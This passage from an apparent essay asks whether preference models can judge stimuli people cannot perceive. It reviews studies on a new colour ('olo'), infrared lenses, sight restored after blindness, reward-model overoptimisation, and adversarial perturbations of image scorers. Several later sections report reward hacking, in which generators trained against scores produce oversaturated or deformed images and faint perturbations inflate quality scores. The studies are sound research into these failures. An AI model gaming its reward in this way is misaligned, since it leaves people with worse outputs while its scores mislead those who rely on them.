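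| Magnetic north, felt through a belt | Yes | Wearers described orientation more than pleasure | Unclear |

### A colour made one cell at a time

The human retina has three types of cone cell, called L, M and S because they respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Colour depends on the ratio of their responses. The M cones' range lies between the other two, and every wavelength in it also excites L or S cones, so M cones never respond alone in ordinary vision.

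Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to show people a new color by stimulating individual cones with a system they call Oz. They first mapped 1,000 to 2,000 cones by type in a small patch of each participant's retina. The participant then stared at a fixed target while the system filmed the patch in infrared and tracked the eye's small, constant movements. A laser swept across the patch, delivering about 100,000 tiny doses of light a second to selected cones. Participants bit hard on a bar to keep still and saw a square the size of a thumbnail at arm's length, according to Scientific American's *This Impossible New Color Is So Rare*.

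When the laser targeted only M cones, participants saw a colour that the team named *olo*, after the ratio 0:1:0 for L, M and S cones. The team estimates that the targeted cones absorbed only a third of the light that cones captured, so no one has yet seen the colour that M cones would produce if they alone responded.

Five people made 222 colour matches. Olo alternated with an adjustable light in the same spot, and the participant turned dials until the two looked the same. In one test, the adjustable light was close to a single wavelength, which is as saturated as natural colours get. Every participant had to add white to olo before it matched, at wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres, so olo was more saturated than the most saturated natural teal. When the system deliberately sent each dose of light two cones away from its target, participants saw the laser's ordinary colour instead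 of olo.

Participants called olo "teal", "green", "blue-greenish" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the nearly single-wavelength lights. They could also tell which way a red line pointed on an olo background, but could only guess when the doses missed their targets.

These tests of discrimination are strong, but Fong and colleagues report no measure of liking. Ren Ng, an author who was also a participant, told PsyPost that seeing olo "surprised me, delighted me, and excited me". He explained that the clear change in hue meant the machine was close to controlling individual cells, so his delight may have been at the engineering rather than the colour. Ng had also expected an extraordinarily green green, but he saw blue-green. He had worked on olo for years and still did not imagine its hue correctly, so people's predictions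 of how much they would like an unseen colour deserve little trust.

### Whether olo is new

Not everyone accepts that olo is new. John Barbur, a vision scientist at City St George's, University of London, said that it "is not a new colour" but a more saturated green (Euronews, 2025). John Mollon, who studies visual perception, agrees that the hue is not new and suspects that people have seen the colour before (Gonville & Caius College, *Explaining the discovery of a 'new' colour*, 2025). Staring at the complementary colour before looking at a blue-green light can also push the retina's colour signals outside their normal range. Mollon says that only an experiment could show whether this older method can match olo. Fong and colleagues note that the colours produced by such methods fade too quickly for precise measurement. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the team can fairly claim a novel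 colour because the signal from the cones is unnatural, although the brain interprets it as a kind of green.

Nobody in this dispute denies that olo has a familiar hue and an unfamiliar saturation. It is therefore more like the exaggerated faces that Perrett's team made than like ultraviolet contrast. In Flatland's terms, the participants discovered a larger plane rather than a third dimension. A preference model trained on ordinary colours could score olo by extrapolating from its scores for saturated teal. The result might be wrong, but the model would not need a new feature to produce it.

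Oz might eventually allow a closer test. Fong and colleagues suggest treating some of a person's cones as if they contained a fourth pigment, to see whether the person gains a new dimension of colour. Gene therapy has already given adult squirrel monkeys a third cone type, and they then behaved like animals with three-colour vision, but monkeys can't describe the experience. If an ultraviolet camera controlled the altered cones, a human participant could describe the pattern in plan B and say whether they liked it. The researchers would still have to choose which cones to alter, and their choice might affect how the pattern looks.

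### Infrared and ultraviolet light

A team at the University of Science and Technology of China made contact lenses that let people see near-infrared light. The lenses contain nanoparticles that absorb infrared and give off visible light. According to *Infrared Contacts Promise Super-Human Vision* in Optics and Photonics News, wearers could tell where the infrared was coming from, recognise simple shapes and read letters from coded flashes. A second version turned three bands of infrared into red, green and blue.

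The lenses worked through closed eyelids, which infrared penetrates better than visible light. Contact Lens Spectrum reports that, in daylight, wearers were 3.7 times as sensitive to infrared with their eyes closed. But Scientific American's *New Contacts Let You See Infrared Light* says that the images are blurry and that only strong sources, such as LEDs, show up. The excitement it quotes is that of a researcher who was watching the wearers. Reactions to a flashing LED would also reveal little about taste, since there is not much in it to find beautiful.

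Some people can already see ultraviolet light. The lens of the eye normally blocks most of it, but the cones behind the lens respond to the part nearest to violet. People who have had a lens removed, and have no ultraviolet-blocking replacement, tend to describe this light as a whitish blue or violet, like a paler version of a colour they already know. The lighting engineers could recruit such people as judges. Their preferences would be direct evidence about how near-ultraviolet patterns look to a human eye, but not about how the patterns would look to someone with a separate ultraviolet cone.

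### Sight after early blindness

People who gain sight after years of blindness start to perceive many new features, and some have described what they liked. In the 1720s the English surgeon William Cheselden treated a 13-year-old boy who had been blind for as long as he could remember. The boy had cataracts. He could tell day from night and, in strong light, distinguish black, white and scarlet, but he couldn't see shapes.

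Cheselden writes in *An Account of Some Observations Made by a Young Gentleman* that the boy found scarlet the most beautiful colour. Black made him very uneasy at first, though he soon got used to it. He liked smooth, regular objects best, but could not judge their shape or say what pleased him about them. He therefore liked some objects more than others before he could discriminate between them, at least in any way he could report.

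The boy's earlier preferences were a poor guide to his new ones. He expected the people he loved most to look the most beautiful and the foods he liked to look the most agreeable, and was surprised when they didn't. Before the operation he thought he would gain little from sight except reading and writing. Afterwards every new object delighted him, and a year later he was still "exceedingly delighted" by the view from Epsom Downs. A system that extrapolated from the wishes he stated while blind would have predicted that walking somewhere new would give him no more pleasure than walking in the garden.

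Nobody should act on some of his early reactions. Some months after the operation, the sight of a Black woman horrified him. Cheselden presents this as part of the boy's continuing unease at the colour black, but the boy had also spent 13 years absorbing the attitudes of the people around him. Even a first reaction through a new sense may therefore reflect old associations as well as the stimulus.

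Two centuries later, *Recovery from Early Blindness* (Gregory and Wallace, 1963) described S.B., a man who had lost his sight at ten months and received corneal grafts in his fifties. Seven weeks after the first graft, he seemed to prefer greens and blues, even in pictures whose contents he could not name. He disliked no colour, whereas a patient described in 1904 had reacted to yellow with great displeasure. Cheselden's boy had preferred scarlet, so these three newly sighted people all reacted differently to colour.

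S.B.'s mood soon fell. On a trip to London he found the buildings dull and the world drab. Gregory and Wallace visited him six months after the operation and felt that he had lost more than he had gained. He had been proud of what he could do as a blind man, and those achievements now seemed small to him. He noticed more and more blemishes in paint and wood. But mirrors fascinated him from the start, and a year later his favourite seat in the pub still faced one. So a person can keep liking particular sights while being disappointed with sight as a whole. The liking for particular sights matters more for the lighting system, because the system has to choose between patterns rather than decide whether people should see them.

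He died in 1960, after months of pain and nervous illness. His wife blamed part of his ill health on mistreatment years earlier, so gaining sight may not have been the main cause of his decline. But Gregory and Wallace found similar crises in older cases. A patient of Franz Mesmer said in 1777 that she would rather go blind again than always feel so uneasy at new sights.

Others were happier. *Analecta*, a medical digest of 1826, describes a woman who gained sight after 46 years and was bewildered but "highly delighted". In an interview for Web of Stories, Richard Gregory contrasted S.B. with Mike May, a champion blind skier who regained sight at 46 and did not become depressed. May had been able to see until he was three, so sight was not entirely new to him. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a 2022 review, contrasts the gloomy early histories with later work by Kalia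 and colleagues, in which almost everyone treated after 5 to 22 years of visual deprivation said their life had improved. Someone could say this because they now find their way around more easily, even if they don't like how things look.

Tests of discrimination show that newly sighted people don't gain every visual ability equally. Pitchaimuthu, Sourav and colleagues (2019), in *Color discrimination is normal after delayed bilateral congenital cataract surgery*, found normal colour discrimination in people who had spent at least their first six months without normal vision. According to *Plasticity of the Dorsal “Spatial” Stream in Visually Deprived Individuals*, S.B. and May could recognise colours and simple shapes but had great difficulty with faces and everyday objects.

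*The Influence of Averageness on Adults’ Perceptions of Attractiveness*, by Vingilis-Jaremko, Maurer and colleagues, compared 12 adults who had missed early visual input because of cataracts with 36 adults who had always seen normally. Participants saw pairs of faces, one altered to be closer to the average face and the other further from it, and chose the more attractive. Both groups tended to favour the more average face, but the cataract patients did so less strongly.

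Vingilis-Jaremko and colleagues conclude that people need early visual experience for averageness to have its full effect on how attractive they find a face. If so, an idealised perceiver who gained ultraviolet vision at 40 might never develop the tastes of one who had it from birth, and the engineers would have to specify which perceiver they meant. But the patients also have trouble processing faces, so, as in Xing's model, their preference may be weaker only because they saw the difference less clearly.

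### Implants and belts

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical pulses on a row of at most about two dozen electrodes in the inner ear. Users generally follow rhythm well but struggle with melody. In 2000 Kate Gfeller and colleagues reported that 83% of 65 adult users enjoyed music less than they had before losing their hearing. Unlike these adults, children born deaf have no memory of how music sounds without an implant. Sandra Trehub and colleagues found that those with implants commonly enjoy music, although the signal they receive is just as crude.

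Training can change both how well people tell stimuli apart and how much they like them. In 2002 Gfeller's group randomly assigned 24 cochlear implant users to 12 weeks of practice with the sounds of musical instruments or to no practice. The trained users became better at recognising the instruments and rated their sound more highly. Random assignment makes this better evidence about acquired taste than any of the histories of restored sight. But as with repeated exposure, the ratings depend partly on the schedule the experimenters chose.

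Some devices add a sense that no human has by nature. In 2005 Saskia Nagel, Peter König and colleagues had four people wear a belt of small motors for six weeks. The motor nearest to magnetic north vibrated. Two of the four described a profound change in how they perceived space. Wearers in a seven-week study from 2016 also reported changes in their perception of space, and trusted their sense of direction more. People value such a belt mostly because it helps them get around. North is therefore more like carbon monoxide, which people care about because of its effects, than like a pattern whose only possible value is how it looks.

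### Whether liking follows the feature or the display

The contact lenses, the belts and the cochlear implants all translate one signal into another. The earlier example, in which the same ultraviolet measurements received different weights when shown as a violet glow and as a grey speckle, used invented numbers. The best real example comes from the mice that tested the infrared lenses. Mice without lenses had no preference between a dark box and one lit with infrared. Mice with lenses tended to choose the dark box, because mice treat darkness as safe. The lenses converted infrared into visible light, which the mice already disliked, and so extended that dislike to infrared.

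People also bring existing tastes to the colours of a display. In 2010 Stephen Palmer and Karen Schloss found that most of the variation in average liking for 32 colours could be predicted from how much people liked objects of those colours. People like blue partly because they like clear sky and clean water, for example, and dislike dark yellow partly because they dislike rotting food. They are therefore likely to prefer an infrared image displayed in blue to the same image in dark yellow.

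Designers usually choose colours for reasons other than viewers' preferences. In *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision*, Fu, Zou and colleagues (2026) built an eyeglass that shows faint infrared as dim red and stronger infrared as bright yellow. They varied the colour because the eye detects small changes in colour better than small changes in brightness. By their calculation, this made differences in infrared intensity about 200 times easier to notice. Longer wavelengths also shift the display towards red, so a red patch can mean either weak infrared or infrared of a longer wavelength. Their human test recorded the eye's electrical response to the display, which showed that the eye detected the signal, but they didn't measure whether anyone enjoyed it.

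Astronomers face the same choice. Images from the James Webb Space Telescope usually show the longest infrared wavelengths as red and the shortest as blue, which keeps the order of the visible spectrum. Lisa Smith, Kimberly Arcand and colleagues found that non-experts tend to read red in space images as hot and blue as cool, while astrophysicists more often do the opposite, since the hottest stars are blue. Someone who likes a nebula because it looks hot may be mistaken about its temperature.

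The method used to make an inaudible sound audible can completely change its character. One kind of bat detector mixes a bat's ultrasonic call with a steady tone, which produces an audible sound at the difference between their frequencies. It makes a pipistrelle sound like a series of wet slaps. Another kind records the call and plays it back ten times slower, as a chirp. Because the same call can produce either sound, a listener who prefers the chirp has not expressed a preference about the ultrasound itself.

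The artist Neil Harbisson, who sees only in shades of grey, wears an antenna that turns colours, and some infrared and ultraviolet light, into musical notes. Harbisson has said that he now dresses to sound good rather than to look good, and he once gave a talk in clothes that formed a C major chord. If the antenna assigned notes to colours differently, the same outfit could have sounded discordant. The colour differences he enjoys are real, but the rules of harmony determine which combinations please him.

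Experimenters could separate the influence of the pattern from that of the display by showing several patterns in several displays. Suppose people rate pattern P at 7 in violet and 4 in brown, and pattern Q at 6 in violet and 3 in brown. Changing the display shifts the ratings by 3 points and changing the pattern shifts them by 1, but people prefer P in both displays. If they rated Q at 5 in brown, the order would depend on the display, and the engineers would have no basis for saying that people prefer either pattern. Even a consistent preference for P might come from something people already value, such as its symmetry.

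### Who takes part

Five participants are enough to show that people can see olo, because each made repeated matches and the misdirected doses provided a comparison within the same eye. It also matters less here that some participants were authors, since they did not know which condition they were seeing and could not make a misdirected dose look like olo by wanting it to.

Neither point would hold for liking. If all five participants had liked olo, the true share of people who like it could still be as low as 55%, because five people drawn at random from such a population would all like it about one time in twenty. These five were also not drawn at random: three were authors, and the other two worked in one of the laboratories involved, although they did not know the study's purpose. Someone who has spent years producing a colour has reasons to like it that other people don't have.

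Self-selection can distort even a large study. Suppose 30% of people would enjoy a new sense, and they are four times as likely as everyone else to volunteer. About 63% of the volunteers will then enjoy it, however many take part. The effect is probably stronger for a product such as the North Sense, a device that vibrates when its wearer faces north, because buyers had to fix it to their chests with piercings.

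Patients who want treatment are a less unusual group, but they may feel indebted to their doctors. The boy Cheselden operated on wept with gratitude whenever he saw him, and it was Cheselden who recorded how much the boy enjoyed seeing. Striking cases are also more likely to be published. Gregory and Wallace learned of S.B. from a newspaper, and they might never have heard of a patient who quietly got used to sight.

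In a fairer test of the lighting system, researchers would lend ultraviolet goggles to a random sample of people, including those who thought the idea was silly, and ask them to compare rooms on the first day and again after several months. The researchers would have to pay participants enough to keep the bored ones from dropping out.

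## Tests of learned preference models on exaggerated and imperceptible inputs

Even if the engineers collected judgements from people wearing ultraviolet goggles, the lighting system would act on the scores of a preference model trained on those judgements. The scores would depend on which features the model learned from the judgements. Researchers have studied this dependence in models that score text and pictures, mostly for features people can perceive.

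### Features that predict people's choices

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven datasets in which people chose between two answers to the same request. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its content and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then expressed the difference using 32 features, about four of which were active for any pair. A language model described each feature in words, and they kept a feature only if another language model could use the description to tell which answer had more of it. Finally, they estimated how an answer's chance of being chosen varied with each feature, after adjusting for length.

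On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), responses with headings and lists had a win rate 19 percentage points higher, and responses that refused the request had a win rate 31 points lower. Reddit users favoured jokes and slang, which people in two of the other datasets disliked. On average, predictions based on the features improved on guessing by about two thirds as much as an ordinary preference model did.

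In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Movva and colleagues examined the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of the requests. Hostility to environmentalism probably wasn't the main reason they lost, since three quarters of the people choosing placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A preference model trained on these choices might mark down any mention of sustainability, even in answer to someone who asked how to reduce waste. The method finds correlations, and a model can learn a feature that didn't cause people's choices.

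Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if the paired answers differ in the relevant feature. Ultraviolet contrast would pass that test whenever two rooms had different lamps, even though we would learn nothing about its value from the judges' choices. The method would also tend to miss influences nobody can put into words, because it drops features it can't describe accurately.

### Separating values from surface features

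When two features always occur together, as ultraviolet contrast and warmth did in one manufacturer's lamps, choices cannot show which one matters. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Deep Value Benchmark* to see which feature language models would follow, pairing moral values with surface features such as formal or informal language. A prompt might list 20 choices in which a user always picked an AI assistant that avoided harm and spoke formally over one that promoted justice and spoke informally. The model then had to predict whether the user would pick an assistant that avoided harm but spoke informally or one that promoted justice but spoke formally.

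The score is the share of predictions that follow the underlying value. Across nine models and 104,725 answers, the score was 0.30, so the models followed the surface feature 70% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues also tried asking the models to reason step by step, and telling them to follow the underlying value.

| Model, from highest to lowest score on the plain question | Plain question | Told to follow the value | Step-by-step reasoning |
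|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Giving the models more examples made almost no difference to the score, which was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 20 or 40. We should expect this, because every example fits both explanations equally well.

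For the same reason, some predictions that lower a model's score may not be errors. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that matches the value is not always reasonable. The results with explicit instructions are harder to justify, because the models were told what to follow and still averaged only 0.33. They did well when the prompt named the values behind the options, which suggests that they had trouble inferring the values from the examples.

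The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. The benchmark also tests what a language model infers from examples in a prompt, which may differ from what a preference model learns in training. Anyone reading the options can see both the value and the surface feature, so a person could settle the question by explaining their choices, which the lighting judges couldn't do for ultraviolet contrast.

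### What happens when a system searches for high scores

As with the slightly wrong lighting weights, a search for high scores can find options that a preference model overrates. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this for text. They needed to know the true score of every answer, so they used a large preference model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its choices. They then searched for answers that scored highly on a smaller model. That model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. When the search generated many answers and kept the best, the gain in the true score followed the formula

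d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the system's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. If α is 2 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 5 when d is 5, and has disappeared by the time d is 10.

Later studies have looked for the same pattern in image generators, and one of them had people compare the pictures. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 20 variations of a prompt, generated a picture from each, and kept the prompt whose picture scored highest, repeating this up to five times. Two of the scores came from existing models, HPSv3 and Q-Align, and the rest came from a new model that predicts a particular person's taste. People then made 7,650 comparisons between pictures without knowing how each one was made. The last column of the table converts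 the ratings into expected win rates on the usual Elo scale.

| Pictures | Rating | Expected wins against the original picture |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the viewer's own taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimised for another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Original, not optimised | 1016 | – |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Optimised for Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

The search for high HPSv3 and Q-Align scores tried at most about 100 candidates per prompt, and people liked the pictures less as a result. Maerten and colleagues describe these pictures as generic and oversaturated. The experiment used only 18 prompts and the tastes of six people, so the exact ratings might change with a larger group.

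Maerten and colleagues tested how well the models predicted which of two ordinary pictures people liked more on average. HPSv3 was right 67.7% of the time and the new model 68.0%. Yet searching with HPSv3 lowered people's approval, while searching with the new model raised it. The new model was trained on pictures from recent generators, so its training data probably resembled the pictures in the search more closely. Held-out checks can miss this kind of failure because they test a model on the usual range of options, and a search soon leaves that range.

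Other studies also report exaggerated colour. In *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a generator was trained against HPSv2, an earlier model in the same series as HPSv3. Its score kept rising, but its pictures began to deteriorate after about 160 training steps and became severely oversaturated. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), a generator started adding unrequested people and drifted towards an anime style. A separate preference model's scores rose at first, then levelled off or fell.

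Raising one score can also lower others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator to raise its score on CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was 7.27% higher, but the scores from two models of human preference were 2.78% and 4.38% lower. All three are model scores, so they don't directly show what people would have thought of the pictures.

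Training an image generator against a score can distort its pictures as well as exaggerate them. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator against several scores and got misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They then tested scoring models on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such a fault. HPS, a human-preference model, scored the faultless picture higher in 53% of pairs, and a widely used aesthetic model did so in 42%. The best existing model they tested reached 68%. People can easily see a duplicated limb, so the perceptual limit here is in the scoring models.

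### Attractive faces

For faces, the exaggerated trait is one people already favour. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces that were all presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real faces, people tended to give higher ranks to those they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

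Preference models showed the same tendency. Mannering and colleagues altered 40 facial attributes one at a time, and in four of the five models they tested, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute. They then gave an image generator the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and adjusted its output for 20 steps to raise the score from HPSv2.1, another model in the HPS series. Contrary to the prompt, the average attractiveness of the faces rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a different generator, it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. A separate model estimated attractiveness, so these figures don't show how much people would have liked the final faces.

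### Requests for ugliness, and real art

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested whether image generators and preference models respect requests for gloomy, blurred or unpleasant pictures, which an artist might want. They had a language model add qualities that guidelines for rating pictures treat as bad to 300 ordinary captions. For each caption, they generated one picture from the original and one from the altered version. Another AI model decided which picture fitted the altered caption better, and its decisions agreed well with people's in a check.

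Given the altered caption, HPSv3 chose the better-fitting picture only 38.1% of the time, worse than guessing. ImageReward, a preference model built on the image-and-text model BLIP, chose it 76.2% of the time, but BLIP itself, without preference training, chose it 96.5% of the time. Understanding the captions was therefore not the main difficulty. Preference training seems to have made ImageReward less responsive to them.

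Guo and colleagues measured how far HPSv3's score fell when each generator received the altered caption, since a large fall suggests that the generator followed the request. The score fell by 3.2 points for Flux Dev but only 1.1 points for DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained further on preferences. In about 64% of cases, DanceFlux's picture for the altered caption fitted that caption no better than its ordinary picture did. The score fell by 9.4 points for Nano Banana, Google's commercial generator, so a widely used generator that makes attractive pictures by default can still make an ugly one on request.

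Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 real artworks in many styles. The artworks received much lower scores than AI-generated pictures, and some preference models ranked them below the output of early generators such as DALL-E mini. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, about 2.3 standard deviations below its average for Nano Banana's ordinary pictures. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and Sap, 2026) found that a model developers use to select training pictures gave its highest scores to realistic landscapes, cityscapes and portraits by Western and Japanese artists.

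Guo and colleagues interpret the low scores as evidence that the models systematically undervalue art. The scores might still predict votes well, because many people comparing two pictures quickly would choose a glossy photograph over *The Scream*. But a model that accurately predicts people's choices can still be a poor guide to what is worth making or keeping. The low scores may also be partly due to the training data, which was mostly AI-generated pictures and photographs, making paintings off-distribution for these models.

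### How far the likeness to supernormal stimuli holds

An oversaturated picture, like the gull chick's red rod, has more of a favoured feature than the cases that shaped the response. Training on pairs also pushes scores away from the rejected options, much as pigeons' strongest response moved away from the unrewarded colour. But none of these studies shows that the models and the animals share a mechanism.

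The chick itself pecks more at the rod, but Maerten's participants voted against the high-scoring pictures, which weakens the comparison. Those pictures were supernormal for the preference model but not for the people whose preferences it was supposed to represent. The faces are a closer match, because the preference for attractive ones came from people, and Perrett's viewers also liked a mildly exaggerated version.

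A duplicated limb probably appears because the score hardly depends on whether limbs are in the right place. It has no counterpart in the gull experiments, since it doesn't exaggerate anything people like. It is closer to the problem Russell warned about, in which an objective leaves out some variables, and to what might happen to the ultraviolet pattern in a room designed for warmth.

### Changes too small to notice

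People can object to saturation, attractiveness and extra limbs because these are visible, but they can't object to a change in a picture that they don't notice, even if it alters the score.

In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that a classifier had labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence and changed its pixel values by about one step on a scale of 256. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They attributed the effect to the number of pixels. Suppose a model adds up a million pixel values, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.00001 points per step. If each value moves two steps in a random direction, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 0.02 points. If each value moves two steps in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 20 points, though the change may look equally faint to a person.

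Researchers then found the same weakness in models that rate picture quality. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) describes a 2022 study that found a single faint pattern that raised the quality score of any picture it was added to, and a 2023 study that found tailoring the pattern to each picture worked better. *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025) examined VMAF, a video quality score developed by Netflix. Small changes could alter the score significantly while the picture still looked good, but the score shifted gradually as the changes grew. In 2021 Maksim Siniukov and colleagues used visible processing to raise VMAF by up to 218.8%, although viewers mostly thought the videos looked the same or worse.

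*BiRQA* (2026) points out that a slight change to an image can change its correct quality score even when its correct label stays the same. A slightly altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, but it may be a very slightly worse picture. "Imperceptible" is also a matter of degree. Changes of two steps influenced Veerabadran's participants, who would have struggled to point them out.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) reports that altering training pictures by more than about 8 steps out of 255 could also change which pictures a preference model scored highly, although people labelling the altered pictures would be unlikely to reject them. Of these experiments, this is the closest to the lighting problem, because the model learns from people's choices but uses a pattern that did not influence those choices. The pattern was still within the range of human sight, however, and none of the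 experiments gave a preference model an input that the judges' eyes could not detect at any strength, such as ultraviolet light.

### Real information that people miss

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of what people overlook in a picture is informative, so training models to ignore all of it would discard useful information. They altered photographs slightly so that an existing classifier would put each one in a randomly chosen category, and relabelled each photograph with that category. Most of the new labels looked wrong to people. A new classifier trained only on these photographs still sorted 63.3% of ordinary ones correctly into ten categories, compared with 10% for guessing. The faint patterns in the altered photographs must therefore have carried real information about the categories.

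Medical images contain information about patients that people cannot see. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a model on photographs of the retina. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, it could tell which was which about 97% of the time, although eye doctors knew of no difference they could use. It also estimated age to within 3.3 years on average. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues found that models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists can't do. The models scored 0.91 to 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. They still did well after filtering removed so much detail that people could hardly recognise the pictures as X-rays.

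In 2024, William Lotter found that technical settings, such as the angle of the X-ray and how the image was processed, affected the models' predictions of race, so the information is not only in patients' bodies. The same year, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger accuracy gaps between groups of patients. Corrections that closed these gaps at the original hospitals often failed at new ones.

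These models predict diagnoses and patient attributes rather than preferences, but a preference model could use the same signals. Suppose doctors rate treatment plans, and bias makes their ratings slightly lower for patients of one race. A model trained on those ratings and the patients' X-rays could learn to give that group lower scores based on features people can't see in the X-rays, even if engineers had removed every mention of race from the records.

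### What people feel and models do not

Models can also lack something that people perceive. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared how people and language models respond to beauty. (Interoception is the sense of what is happening inside one's own body.) In an earlier study, more than 500 people rated the beauty of 347 pictures and reported their emotions and bodily sensations. Abe and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash the same questions.

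The models' beauty ratings were about 1.3 points higher than people's on a nine-point scale, but rose and fell with the human averages almost one for one. An individual's ratings differed more from another person's than from any model's. Beauty was associated with joy and admiration in both people's and models' answers, but was strongly associated with awe only in the models'.

The answers about the body differed much more. In people's answers, beauty was associated with sensations in the upper abdomen only. Most of the models' answers lacked this link and instead showed an association between beauty and less sensation in the hands and feet. Language models have no bodies, so their answers presumably reflect how people write about beauty, and people may rarely mention the abdomen when they do. Abe and colleagues also suggest that training models to behave well could have distorted the answers.

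A language model's close match with people's ratings of ordinary pictures is weak evidence that it can predict how an ultraviolet pattern would look to someone who could see it. Language models learn from what people have written, which includes many descriptions of sunsets and faces but none of how a room looks through an ultraviolet cone. If human liking depends partly on a bodily response, the model would also have to predict how the body would respond to something no one has seen.

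## Tests of methods for extending a learned preference

A system that can't predict how people would respond to something no one has seen might still detect that their choices are consistent with more than one response. Some researchers have built systems that look for rival explanations of people's choices and ask people which is right. Others let people teach a system a feature it lacks, move a model's categories closer to human ones, or make a system more cautious where several models disagree.

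### Finding rival rules and asking a person

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) uses the example of a classifier that has to tell cows from camels. In its training pictures, all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand, so sorting by animal and sorting by background both give perfect results. Ordinary training tends to find only the simpler rule. The paper's method, DivDis, trains a network with several outputs, called heads, each of which has to label the training pictures correctly. Training also penalizes any statistical link between the heads' answers on a set of unlabeled pictures, which includes some cows on sand.

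The penalty uses mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's. Rewarding disagreement alone could fail, because two heads could give opposite answers to every new picture while relying on the same feature.

The program then picks the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the program keeps the head that got the most right. One labelled picture of a cow in a desert could be enough to choose between the heads.

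Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on pictures of birds. In the training pictures, waterbirds were always on water and landbirds were always on land. DivDis classified 82.4% of birds correctly in the hardest combination of bird and background. Two networks trained separately reached 34.8%, and picking the better of the two in the same way raised this to 36.0%. Both separate networks had probably learned the background, so the person had no good rule to choose.

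Aligned AI, a company that Armstrong co-founded, has used the same example of cows and camels to explain *concept extrapolation*, its term for extending a learned concept to new cases. In one of its tests, the labelled pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the word doesn't match the expression. A program must use both sets of pictures to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words.

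A score of 75% on this test means little, because two classifiers that both read the words would get every word right and half the expressions, which averages 75%. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when one in ten unlabelled pictures had the wrong word. One commenter objected that the task was closer to sorting pictures into four groups than to coping with an unfamiliar situation. This seems fair, because the unlabelled pictures already contain every combination in the test.

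*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to an agent that acts in the video game of the same name, where a character runs past monsters and lava to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The researchers then moved the coin to random places.

Their program, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate reward functions that matched the two goals. It then showed a person a high-scoring picture for each and asked which was right. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. A "prudent" version skipped the question and maximised the average of the two rewards.

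| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.4% |
| ACE, pursuing the goal a person chose | 71.7% |

The ordinary agent got the coin mostly by running into it on the way. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back. This difference in behaviour is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages, which also depend on how well an agent avoids monsters. The ACE agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Armstrong told Fortune (2023) that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company hoped eventually to need none.

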